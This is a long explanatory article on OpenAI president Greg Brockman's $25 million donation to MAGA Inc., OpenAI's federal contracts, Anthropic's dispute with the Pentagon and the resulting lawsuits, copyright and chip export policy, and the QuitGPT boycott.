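On August 6, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that each federal agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. GSA (2025) called the agreement the first of its kind. The previous price was $191 per user per year, according to a spokesperson cited in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

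OpenAI still had to pay for computing and employee training, so it presumably lost money on every agency that signed up, but it gained users who might later pay. Agencies normally go through a long purchasing process before they can try a new product, but the $1 price gave them little reason to hesitate. Once employees have learned to use ChatGPT and built it into their work, switching to a rival takes time and retraining. OpenAI could also tell cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, that the federal government used its product.

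Under GSA's next agreement with OpenAI, agencies can pay for what they use, at a 50% discount, for 27 months from October 1, 2026. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. Laura Stanton, a GSA official, said in the agency's announcement that the earlier deals had let agencies try the technology before committing to it, and that paying by use was the "next logical step." The new agreement sets no minimum purchase, so OpenAI earns money from it only if agencies keep using its models.

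The $1 offer was also a favor to the administration. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) presented it as a way to carry out Trump's AI policy. At $191 per user, the Brockmans' $25 million would have paid for about 131,000 federal employees, while the offer covered the entire executive branch. Most agencies would never have bought that many subscriptions, so the discount was worth less than the list price implies. Still, the offer came five weeks before Brockman's donation and may have earned OpenAI more goodwill than the donation earned him.

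Anthropic had a GSA agreement too. It announced one the same month, covering the executive, legislative and judicial branches.

### Sales after the gift

In October 2025, about five weeks after the donation, U.S. Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year, $3.5 million award for training on an AI platform. HigherGov lists both this award and the June agreement as competed. This is weak evidence against favoritism, because the database does not show how many bidders there were for the June agreement, and a contract can be listed as competed even when there was very little competition.

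OpenAI next announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, a website that gives the military's 3 million uniformed and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon had launched the site in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and it announced ChatGPT's addition on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the company as joining the other leading labs there.

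The military version of ChatGPT then took more than six months to arrive. It launched on August 31, 2026, the same day as a version of xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk, though Breaking Defense had reported in February that Grok was already on the site. The Pentagon had approved ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified information, a level of certification that Anthropic had held since June 2025. This timeline shows no sign that the Brockmans' money sped up OpenAI's security reviews.

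The June agreement and the Cyber Command award total about $5.5 million in recorded commitments, roughly 0.06% of $10 billion and less than a quarter of what the Brockmans gave. OpenAI's federal revenue is certainly higher. The company has worked with NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories, agencies can buy its models through other companies, and it has not published a price for the classified agreement. But even the full $200 million from the Pentagon would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size, so Brockman would have had little reason to spend $25 million of his own money to win contracts like these.

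The government can affect an AI company's revenue far more by excluding it than by buying from it, as Anthropic learned in early 2026.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without human control. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

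In the fall of 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar language in every contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI would have to accept it too.

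Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind, because AI could assemble lawfully collected scraps of information about Americans on a scale that legislators had never considered. He therefore believed a promise to obey existing law would not protect people. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

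Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk to national security, which would restrict its use in federal work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. It is hard to reconcile designating the company a danger to the military with treating it as essential.

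A serious argument for Hegseth's position is that elected leaders and the officers under them are accountable for military decisions, while a company that sells software is not. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would need to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, which no commander would want to do during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people relying on it. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but it does not require declaring the first one a security threat.

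Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump responded with a post calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordering every agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Defense Department and some other agencies to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic.

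Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries. Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge, so its estimate may be high. Even a tenth of the estimated loss in total revenue would be many times OpenAI's recorded Pentagon awards.

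### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, Fortune (2026) reported. In a memo that Thursday, Altman had already told staff that OpenAI would push in its own negotiations for the same limits on weapons and surveillance as Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two match Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI said its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

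The contract's wording is weaker than that suggests. It lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," the kind of clause Anthropic had refused. It forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." This restriction doesn't apply to a weapon if none of these requires human control over it. The department's 2023 directive, which the contract cites, requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them.

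OpenAI also says that the contract locks in current laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published language only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the weapons directive but not for the laws and policies that determine when a human must be in control.

The original text also relied on existing law to address surveillance. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added language on March 2 that prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. This addresses much of Amodei's concern, since the government can buy a lot of information that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The ban covers "intentional" surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the military gathers while looking for something else. The department also confirmed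 that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI's stronger protections are technical. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of handing them over, keeps full control of its safety software, and involves employees with security clearances in the work. It can therefore check for itself whether the department is crossing the company's limits, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon could not use a cloud service because it would need the model on board. This argument is less convincing for a weapon with a dependable data link.

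OpenAI accepted a looser rule and got a better means of enforcing it. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to employees. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that other critics doubted whether the limits would hold under existing law. Their doubts are strongest on weapons, where a change in department policy could matter a great deal.

OpenAI told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked it to offer all AI labs the same terms. About 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a court brief in its support.

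### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9, 2026.

#### The California case

One statute lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. Congress passed it after growing worried in 2010 about foreign attacks on military technology, and it defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must decide in writing that doing so is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

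Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them publicly, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

Her reasoning centered on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Its lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was otherwise no more dangerous than any other AI model whose inner workings are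 opaque.

The remaining justification was "trust." Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press," which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation. She also doubted that officials believed their own warning. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

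#### The Washington case

The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the government had rarely used the law before and could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

This court was much more deferential. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a contained financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation.

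On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for it. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

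The argument from unpredictability also applies to OpenAI's models. If an opaque model is a supply-chain risk, the department took on the same kind of risk when it signed with OpenAI. Only the distrust was specific to Anthropic, and the two courts disagreed about how far a judge may question the secretary's word on it.

Lin's decision protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but the appeals court's decision allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

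In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November.

### Whether the gift helped OpenAI

Amodei connected Anthropic's treatment to the donation. In the February 27 memo, which The Information obtained and The Decoder quoted, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump (while OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot)." He also cited Anthropic's support for AI regulation, its refusal to drop its limits, and its failure to offer "dictator-style praise." Futurism noted that Altman had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

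Amodei knew the negotiations well, but he wrote the memo to his staff within hours of a disaster, about a competitor he plainly resented. Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologized for the memo. He offered no evidence that any official had mentioned the donation. His claim also concerned why the government disliked Anthropic, not why it chose OpenAI.

Officials gave other reasons. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and Michael cited its contract terms, its statements to the press, and an executive's question about the use of Claude in an operation. Lin rejected much of this as a pretext and found that officials were motivated by anger at public criticism. Her ruling provides a well-documented explanation that doesn't involve money. It doesn't rule out a role for money, however, because Anthropic's claims in her court concerned speech,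 fair procedure and the limits of the statute, not donations.

The earlier contracts are poor evidence that the donation helped OpenAI win government business. The $200 million agreement and the $1 offer both came before it. Anthropic had similar deals, though by Amodei's account it had given Trump nothing. Google also joined GenAI.mil before OpenAI did. OpenAI was the first to sign GSA's discounted pay-by-use agreement in 2026, but it had also been first with the $1 offer in 2025, before the donation, and GSA invited other companies to seek similar terms.

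The classified agreement is a harder case. It came 24 weeks after the donation and about eight weeks after the press reported the donation, so officials could easily have known about the money. The department also accepted from OpenAI a risk close to the one it said it feared from Anthropic. By the reasoning in Michael's memo, OpenAI should have worried him more, because it runs its models on servers it controls and can update the software that screens their use, whereas Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was installed.

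The simplest explanation is that OpenAI accepted the wording "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic didn't. Hegseth had required that wording from every supplier in January, and in February he told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The rule was public and OpenAI met it, although Axios counted procurement among the tools the administration uses to steer the AI industry without clear rules. The department also needed a replacement quickly, and few companies could supply one.

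Michael's March 4 email supports the same conclusion. If he was willing to sign a contract with Anthropic five days after Trump denounced it, the obstacle was probably the terms and the public quarrel, not the lack of a contribution. He soon announced that no negotiations were under way, but by April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Two months later, it imposed export controls on the model.

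The donation could still have affected how much officials trusted OpenAI, and the designation depended on trust. Officials who saw Brockman as a friend of the president might have been more willing to believe that his company would not interfere with a military operation. Showing this would require internal messages from the last week of February 2026 or an account from someone who took part in the OpenAI talks. Contract databases record the sum, the dates and whether an award was competed, but not why officials trusted one supplier over another.

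## Copyright and chip exports

OpenAI's requests on copyright and chip exports drew less comment when the press reported the Brockmans' gift in January 2026. The administration has much less power over copyright than over chip exports. Courts decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal, and the president can do little more than state an opinion. The Commerce Department mostly controls chip exports and can approve or refuse a shipment without asking Congress. Before the gift, Trump had already sided with AI developers on copyright and repealed the export rule OpenAI wanted changed. He later did the opposite of what OpenAI had asked on chip sales to China.

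### OpenAI's case for fair use

The Copyright Act requires judges deciding whether copying is fair use to weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor is decisive, and the outcome depends on the facts of each case.

Lehane's March 2025 submission concentrated on purpose and market effect. He wrote that OpenAI's models extract patterns and "contextual insights" from existing works to create something new, and that this does not erode the works' commercial value. The claim about purpose is fairly strong, since a model that has learned grammar from a novel is no substitute for the novel. The claim about market effect is more doubtful, since a newspaper can lose readers to a chatbot that summarizes its reporting, even if the chatbot never repeats a sentence. The New York Times, which sued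 OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleges that their models repeated its articles almost word for word.

Lehane also argued from national security, writing that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, so if American companies lacked fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over." None of the four fair use factors concerns copying by foreign competitors, so this is at most a reason to change the law. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint that China's Communist Party regards violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw."

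Yet Lehane did not ask for a new law, even though he listed the United States among the countries that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute." He instead proposed that the government resist foreign copyright regimes such as the European Union's, which lets rights holders opt out of AI training. He also wanted it to check whether other countries were denying American developers data, release more of its own data, and weigh in on court cases. He may have avoided asking Congress for an exemption because the request could look like an admission that existing law didn't protect OpenAI, which was already defending itself in court.

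A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes, so OpenAI could owe as much as $15 billion if it lost a case involving 100,000 works.

### Trump's support and its limits

The AI Action Plan made no recommendation on copyright, but Trump discussed it when he launched the plan on July 23, 2025. He said that an AI program could not succeed if it had to pay for every article and book it learned from, and that China did not pay. He compared training to a person reading a book, though he accepted that AI should not plagiarize. His position was close to OpenAI's, and he stated it seven weeks before the Brockmans donated to MAGA Inc.

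The speech had no legal effect, because Congress writes copyright law and the courts interpret it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California had already ruled for Anthropic and Meta on fair use, although the judge in Meta's case warned that training on protected works without permission would often be illegal. Neither ruling binds the New York court handling a group of suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Those suits were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

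A donor to the president's super PAC had less to gain on copyright than on any of OpenAI's other interests in Washington. The Justice Department could file a brief supporting OpenAI, which is roughly what Lehane had asked for, but the judge could ignore it. There is no clear evidence that the department has filed one, although it was willing to join xAI's lawsuit in Colorado. A brief that persuaded the judge would also help every other developer that trains on copyrighted work, including Anthropic.

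### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule," which limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three groups, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A small set of close allies could buy the chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. All other countries fell into a large middle group.

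Each country in the middle group could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, from 2025 to 2027. It could double that cap by signing an agreement with the US government. A single company could buy about 1,700 a year without a license. Data center operators could exceed the national cap if they met strict security and reporting standards, but a trusted American cloud provider could not put more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of these countries. The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of the most powerful models.

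The policy was meant to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and a few allied countries without stopping ordinary trade. It also gave Washington something to bargain with. But the middle group included Israel, Poland, Switzerland and India, and several of their governments complained.

OpenAI had asked to keep these groups but expand the top one, which would have no caps. Under Lehane's plan, a country could join it by committing to "democratic AI principles" and posing little risk of passing chips on to China. Only countries with a record of letting restricted chips leak would stay in the middle group. In return for freer access, data centers in the top group might have to refuse Chinese equipment and stay out of the hands of Chinese-controlled companies.

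This plan suited a company that sells its models around the world and wanted to build data centers abroad. But the Carnegie Endowment, which had no such business, also recommended keeping the tiers and enlarging the favored group.

Nvidia strongly opposed the rule, while Anthropic supported it as a way to stop smuggling through shell companies in third countries, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. At the Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD urged Washington to promote chip exports, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. The Commerce Department said the same day that it would replace the rule with something simpler.

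The administration revoked the rule days later, just before companies had to start complying on May 15. By July, officials were considering not replacing it, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. The revocation removed the caps, as OpenAI had wanted, four months before Brockman's donation, but it also removed the tiers OpenAI had wanted to keep. The result was closer to what Nvidia wanted.

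### The data center in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE on May 22, 2025, about a week after the repeal. The Emirati company G42 is building the planned one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, so a gigawatt would run about 700,000 of them, or 14 times the ordinary national cap under the diffusion rule. Even a trusted operator would have had trouble fitting such a site within its limits.

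The repeal removed the cap, but the Commerce Department still had to license the chips for the Abu Dhabi project under older controls that remained in force. Since 2023 the government had restricted chip exports to a group of Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries, including the United Arab Emirates, partly because it feared that chips would end up in China. In July 2025 Semafor noted a Wall Street Journal report that Trump's plan to allow such exports was in limbo because officials were worried about China gaining access.

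OpenAI left much of this work to its partner Oracle. That October, OpenAI's infrastructure chief, Peter Hoeschele, said Oracle had become a "one-stop-shop for any country," which included dealing with export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025).

The Commerce Department began granting the licenses soon after the Brockmans' gift. In October it approved some Nvidia sales to the Emirates for data centers run by American companies, and on November 19 it authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. At about two kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use around 70 megawatts, or 7% of the planned gigawatt, so the full site would need many more approvals.

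Trump's appointees made a favorable decision within ten weeks of the gift, as one would expect if the money had helped. The decision also fits a bargain Trump had struck with the Emirati government in May, which included Emirati investment in the United States. Humain, a Saudi company, received the same allowance as G42 on the same day. Gulf diplomacy explains both approvals, while Brockman's donation would explain only G42's. Still, anyone waiting for a series of discretionary licenses has a reason to stay in favor with the officials who issue them.

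### Chips for China

OpenAI asked the government to be stricter with China. Lehane wanted to keep the existing controls on advanced chips and suggested extending them to the chips developers need to run models on a large scale and for reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.

At first the administration moved in that direction. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had previously allowed, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The department reversed itself in July, according to Brookings, and Trump defended the reversal by calling the H20 "obsolete." Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, so the reversal had little effect.

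The administration moved further from OpenAI's position after the Brockmans' gift. Ten weeks later, in November 2025, White House officials were urging Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chipmakers offer restricted chips to American buyers before selling them to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nvidia opposed the bill. OpenAI stood to benefit directly from it, since few American companies need chips more.

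In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Still, the approvals were a clear defeat for the policy OpenAI had recommended, and Alibaba and Tencent both develop models that compete with OpenAI's.

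### OpenAI's silence

On October 20, 2026, Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pressing for controls on chip exports to China. Its sources were congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of the company's position. Supporters of tighter limits had counted on OpenAI's help and planned to attach the limits to the annual defense bill after the midterm elections. One aide complained that the company's "silence is doing Nvidia's work for it" (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*).

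These sources were anonymous, and at least some of them wanted to embarrass OpenAI into helping. But OpenAI's public statements support their account. In March 2025 the company asked for "strict export controls" on China. In a letter to the White House that October, it asked for looser export rules for AI safety testing, and a policy framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line about strengthening controls, without mentioning China. Some of its staff were unsure where it stood. Noam Brown, a senior research scientist, posted a news story about the changing stance in a company Slack channel and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" (reported in The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*).

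About three weeks after the Politico story, OpenAI responded by backing a push in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Seyfferth (2026) in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*.

In those three weeks, Democrats had won both houses of Congress. On November 12, Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, said support for limiting chip exports to China was growing (The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)).

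Three bills were candidates for inclusion in the defense bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to catch smuggling, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. The administration was still resisting in late November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were necessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

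### The president or the supplier

OpenAI had two good reasons to keep quiet before November, and they are hard to separate because Trump and Huang were allies on this issue. Nvidia had completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026 and was guaranteeing payments on the Ohio data center, OpenAI's largest project, so OpenAI would likely hesitate to campaign against Nvidia's sales.

A lobbyist quoted by Politico gave the political explanation, saying "They got the message" and that there was no appetite for challenging the president. The November reversal makes this the more likely main reason. OpenAI depended on Nvidia's guarantee as much after the midterms as before them, but supporting controls had become much safer politically once Republican leaders were doing it too. However, Nvidia was also in turmoil and poorly placed to punish a customer, so OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia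 can't be ruled out as an explanation.

Anthropic's behavior also suggests that taking Nvidia's money did not oblige a company to stay silent. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, yet Amodei lobbied Congress the following February for a ban on selling certain chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic left a technology trade group that was trying to soften the chip bills. But Anthropic relied on Nvidia less than OpenAI did and was already on bad terms with the White House, so it had less to lose with either by speaking out.

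Within three months of the Brockmans' $25 million gift, the administration moved against OpenAI's stated position on chip exports to China, an obvious issue on which to use any influence the gift had given the company. OpenAI then softened its position until support in Congress made a firmer one politically safer. On this issue, the White House seems to have influenced OpenAI rather than the other way around.

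## How commentators, Brockman and OpenAI staff explained the donation

OpenAI's requests to the federal government do not explain why Greg Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. He said he was supporting good AI policy. Reporters and activists mostly thought he was trying to win Trump's favor for OpenAI or following the rest of the technology industry. Their evidence was largely circumstantial, and some of it concerned policies that predated the gift. The clearest consequences of Brockman's political giving were inside OpenAI, where employees objected to the Brockmans' separate donation to Leading the Future, and Brockman dropped a plan to double it.

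### The first reports

Brockman published his explanation on X on December 31, 2025, two days before Bloomberg reported the donation, so he was probably preparing for the disclosure. He wrote that he and Anna had "started getting involved politically" that year and wanted to support pro-innovation policies and "constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector." He also praised the administration's willingness to engage with people who work on AI. The sentences from the post that Field (2026) quoted in *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor*, in The Verge, name no super PAC or particular law.

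Bloomberg led its coverage with the midterm elections rather than anything OpenAI wanted from the government. It described the money as a fund to help Republicans keep control of Congress and grouped Brockman with large donors from cryptocurrency and finance.

The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* followed within days and named a federal interest for OpenAI, which would benefit from the lighter regulation Trump had promised, including his plan to regulate AI nationally instead of state by state. It suggested that donors like Brockman might also want access to officials. Its only evidence was that the administration's policy suited OpenAI, but the policy suited every other AI developer too. The Decoder also wrote that Brockman had not commented on his support for Trump, apparently overlooking the New Year's Eve post.

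In passages that Briefly excerpted, SFGate more bluntly called the gift a sign of Brockman's political allegiances and of OpenAI's attempt to "curry favor" with the administration. It mentioned the company's data centers, the light regulation it had faced so far and the effect of AI on jobs. It also noted that Trump's attempt to cut green energy production hurt OpenAI because it could slow the construction of data centers. This slightly supports the claim that OpenAI was seeking favor, since a company has more reason to court a government that is getting in its way. But SFGate did not show that Brockman or anyone else at OpenAI had raised energy policy with the people who received the money.

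By January 12, a forum user who linked to the SFGate article was already telling people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

Later that month, during the week of the Davos conference, The Information published a long profile of the couple. It reported that they had attended a White House state dinner for the Saudi crown prince in November, two other White House dinners in the fall, and Trump's Kennedy Center Honors. It also reported that the donations had surprised some people close to Brockman, as NOTUS later noted.

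These invitations are the most concrete sign in the January coverage that the Brockmans had access to Trump's circle, but they are hard to attribute to the donation. Many technology executives attended the Saudi dinner, including Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, and OpenAI had been on good terms with the White House since Stargate's launch. Attendance also doesn't show what the guests asked for.

Abram Brown, who edits The Information's weekend section, drew a harsher conclusion from his colleagues' reporting. He wrote that Brockman had apparently never held strong political beliefs and that the donations looked mostly like an "opportunistic bid to win favor" with Trump. He also doubted that the bid would bring lasting favor, because he considered the president very easily swayed.

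### After the killings in Minneapolis

On January 24, 2026, federal agents taking part in an immigration crackdown shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Agents had killed Renee Good on January 7. In her article two days after Pretti's death, Field wrote that his killing had revived online discussion of the Brockmans' donation, which had been public for more than three weeks.

Opinions about supporting Trump changed during January, though nothing new had come out about the donation itself. Early in the month, the obvious question was what Brockman wanted for OpenAI. By the end of the month, critics were asking how he could fund the political operation of a president whose agents had killed two people on the streets of an American city.

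Employees from across the technology industry, including several at OpenAI, signed a letter asking their chief executives to cancel all contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and publicly condemn the agency's actions. According to the letter's website, Trump had threatened in October to send the National Guard to San Francisco but backed down after industry leaders called the White House. The letter's organizers wanted those leaders to call again. By this logic, Brockman, who had just given $25 million to the president's super PAC, was an obvious person to ask, whatever he had originally hoped to gain from the donation.

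Field focused on a different federal issue, state AI laws. She cited OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 53, the late changes that weakened New York's RAISE Act after coordinated lobbying, and the passage in Trump's AI Action Plan about withholding funds from states with burdensome rules. Her evidence was better than what most commentators offered because it matched a documented request from OpenAI with a documented federal policy, although the plan came before the donation.

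She also contrasted Brockman's recent posts with one he co-wrote in 2019, which argued for addressing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "before it is created." By the end of 2025 he was recommending a "growth-focused mindset" toward new technology. This change does not reveal much about his motive, because a person can come to favor lighter rules after changing his mind about the dangers, after his company has grown rich, or because of both.

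### The QuitGPT boycott

The donation also led to a consumer boycott called QuitGPT. A loose coalition of activists and digital organizers created it after public records revealed the Brockmans' gifts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Organizers interviewed in *Raving Against the Machine* called the donation "the spark."

QuitGPT mainly asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The organizers' reasons grew to include OpenAI's government work, the effects of chatbots on mental health, and what they described as dishonesty among the company's leaders. According to Futurism, they wrote that these leaders were "cozying up to Trump while ICE is killing Americans." They would have objected to where the money went even if Brockman had received nothing and the administration had ignored every request OpenAI made.

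They could also point to a modest direct connection between OpenAI and ICE. A Department of Homeland Security inventory of AI systems listed a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that ICE used to screen job applicants' résumés. The actor Mark Ruffalo, the campaign's best-known supporter, turned this into the claim that "their tech powers ICE," as Townhall reported. He also called Brockman Trump's biggest donor. The couple's gift was the largest in MAGA Inc.'s filing for the second half of 2025, but the Brennan Center found that Crypto.com's parent company had given the committee more in total, $30 million.

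It is unclear how many people left ChatGPT. One Instagram post about the boycott drew roughly 36 million views. Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC* reported that organizers counted more than 17,000 signups and the campaign's website claimed 700,000 commitments, but it found no independent proof of mass cancellations. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer, canceled his $20-a-month plan and said the donation was the last straw.

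At that price, 17,000 lost subscribers would cost OpenAI about $4 million a year, or about 0.04% of its annual revenue as of mid-2025. If all 700,000 pledges came from paying customers who then left for a year, the loss would be $168 million, almost seven times the gift. Any loss fell on OpenAI, which said the donation was none of its business. The true figure could be well below both estimates, since a pledge is easy to make and some people who pledged may never have paid for ChatGPT.

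The boycotters soon had other grievances. After OpenAI signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the organizers held a rally outside its headquarters. They said that public and employee pressure had real effects on AI companies, and cited Altman's admission at a staff meeting that he had handled the Pentagon deal badly. He was talking about the deal, so his admission is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI regretted the donation.

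### Brockman's defense in February

In mid-February, Wired published an interview in which Brockman defended his political spending. He described AI as potentially the most impactful technology ever created, and said that getting it right and making it benefit everyone mattered most. He said he was spending more on politics because the public was turning against AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* reported this alongside a September 2025 Pew Research Center poll, in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 10% were more excited than concerned about AI.

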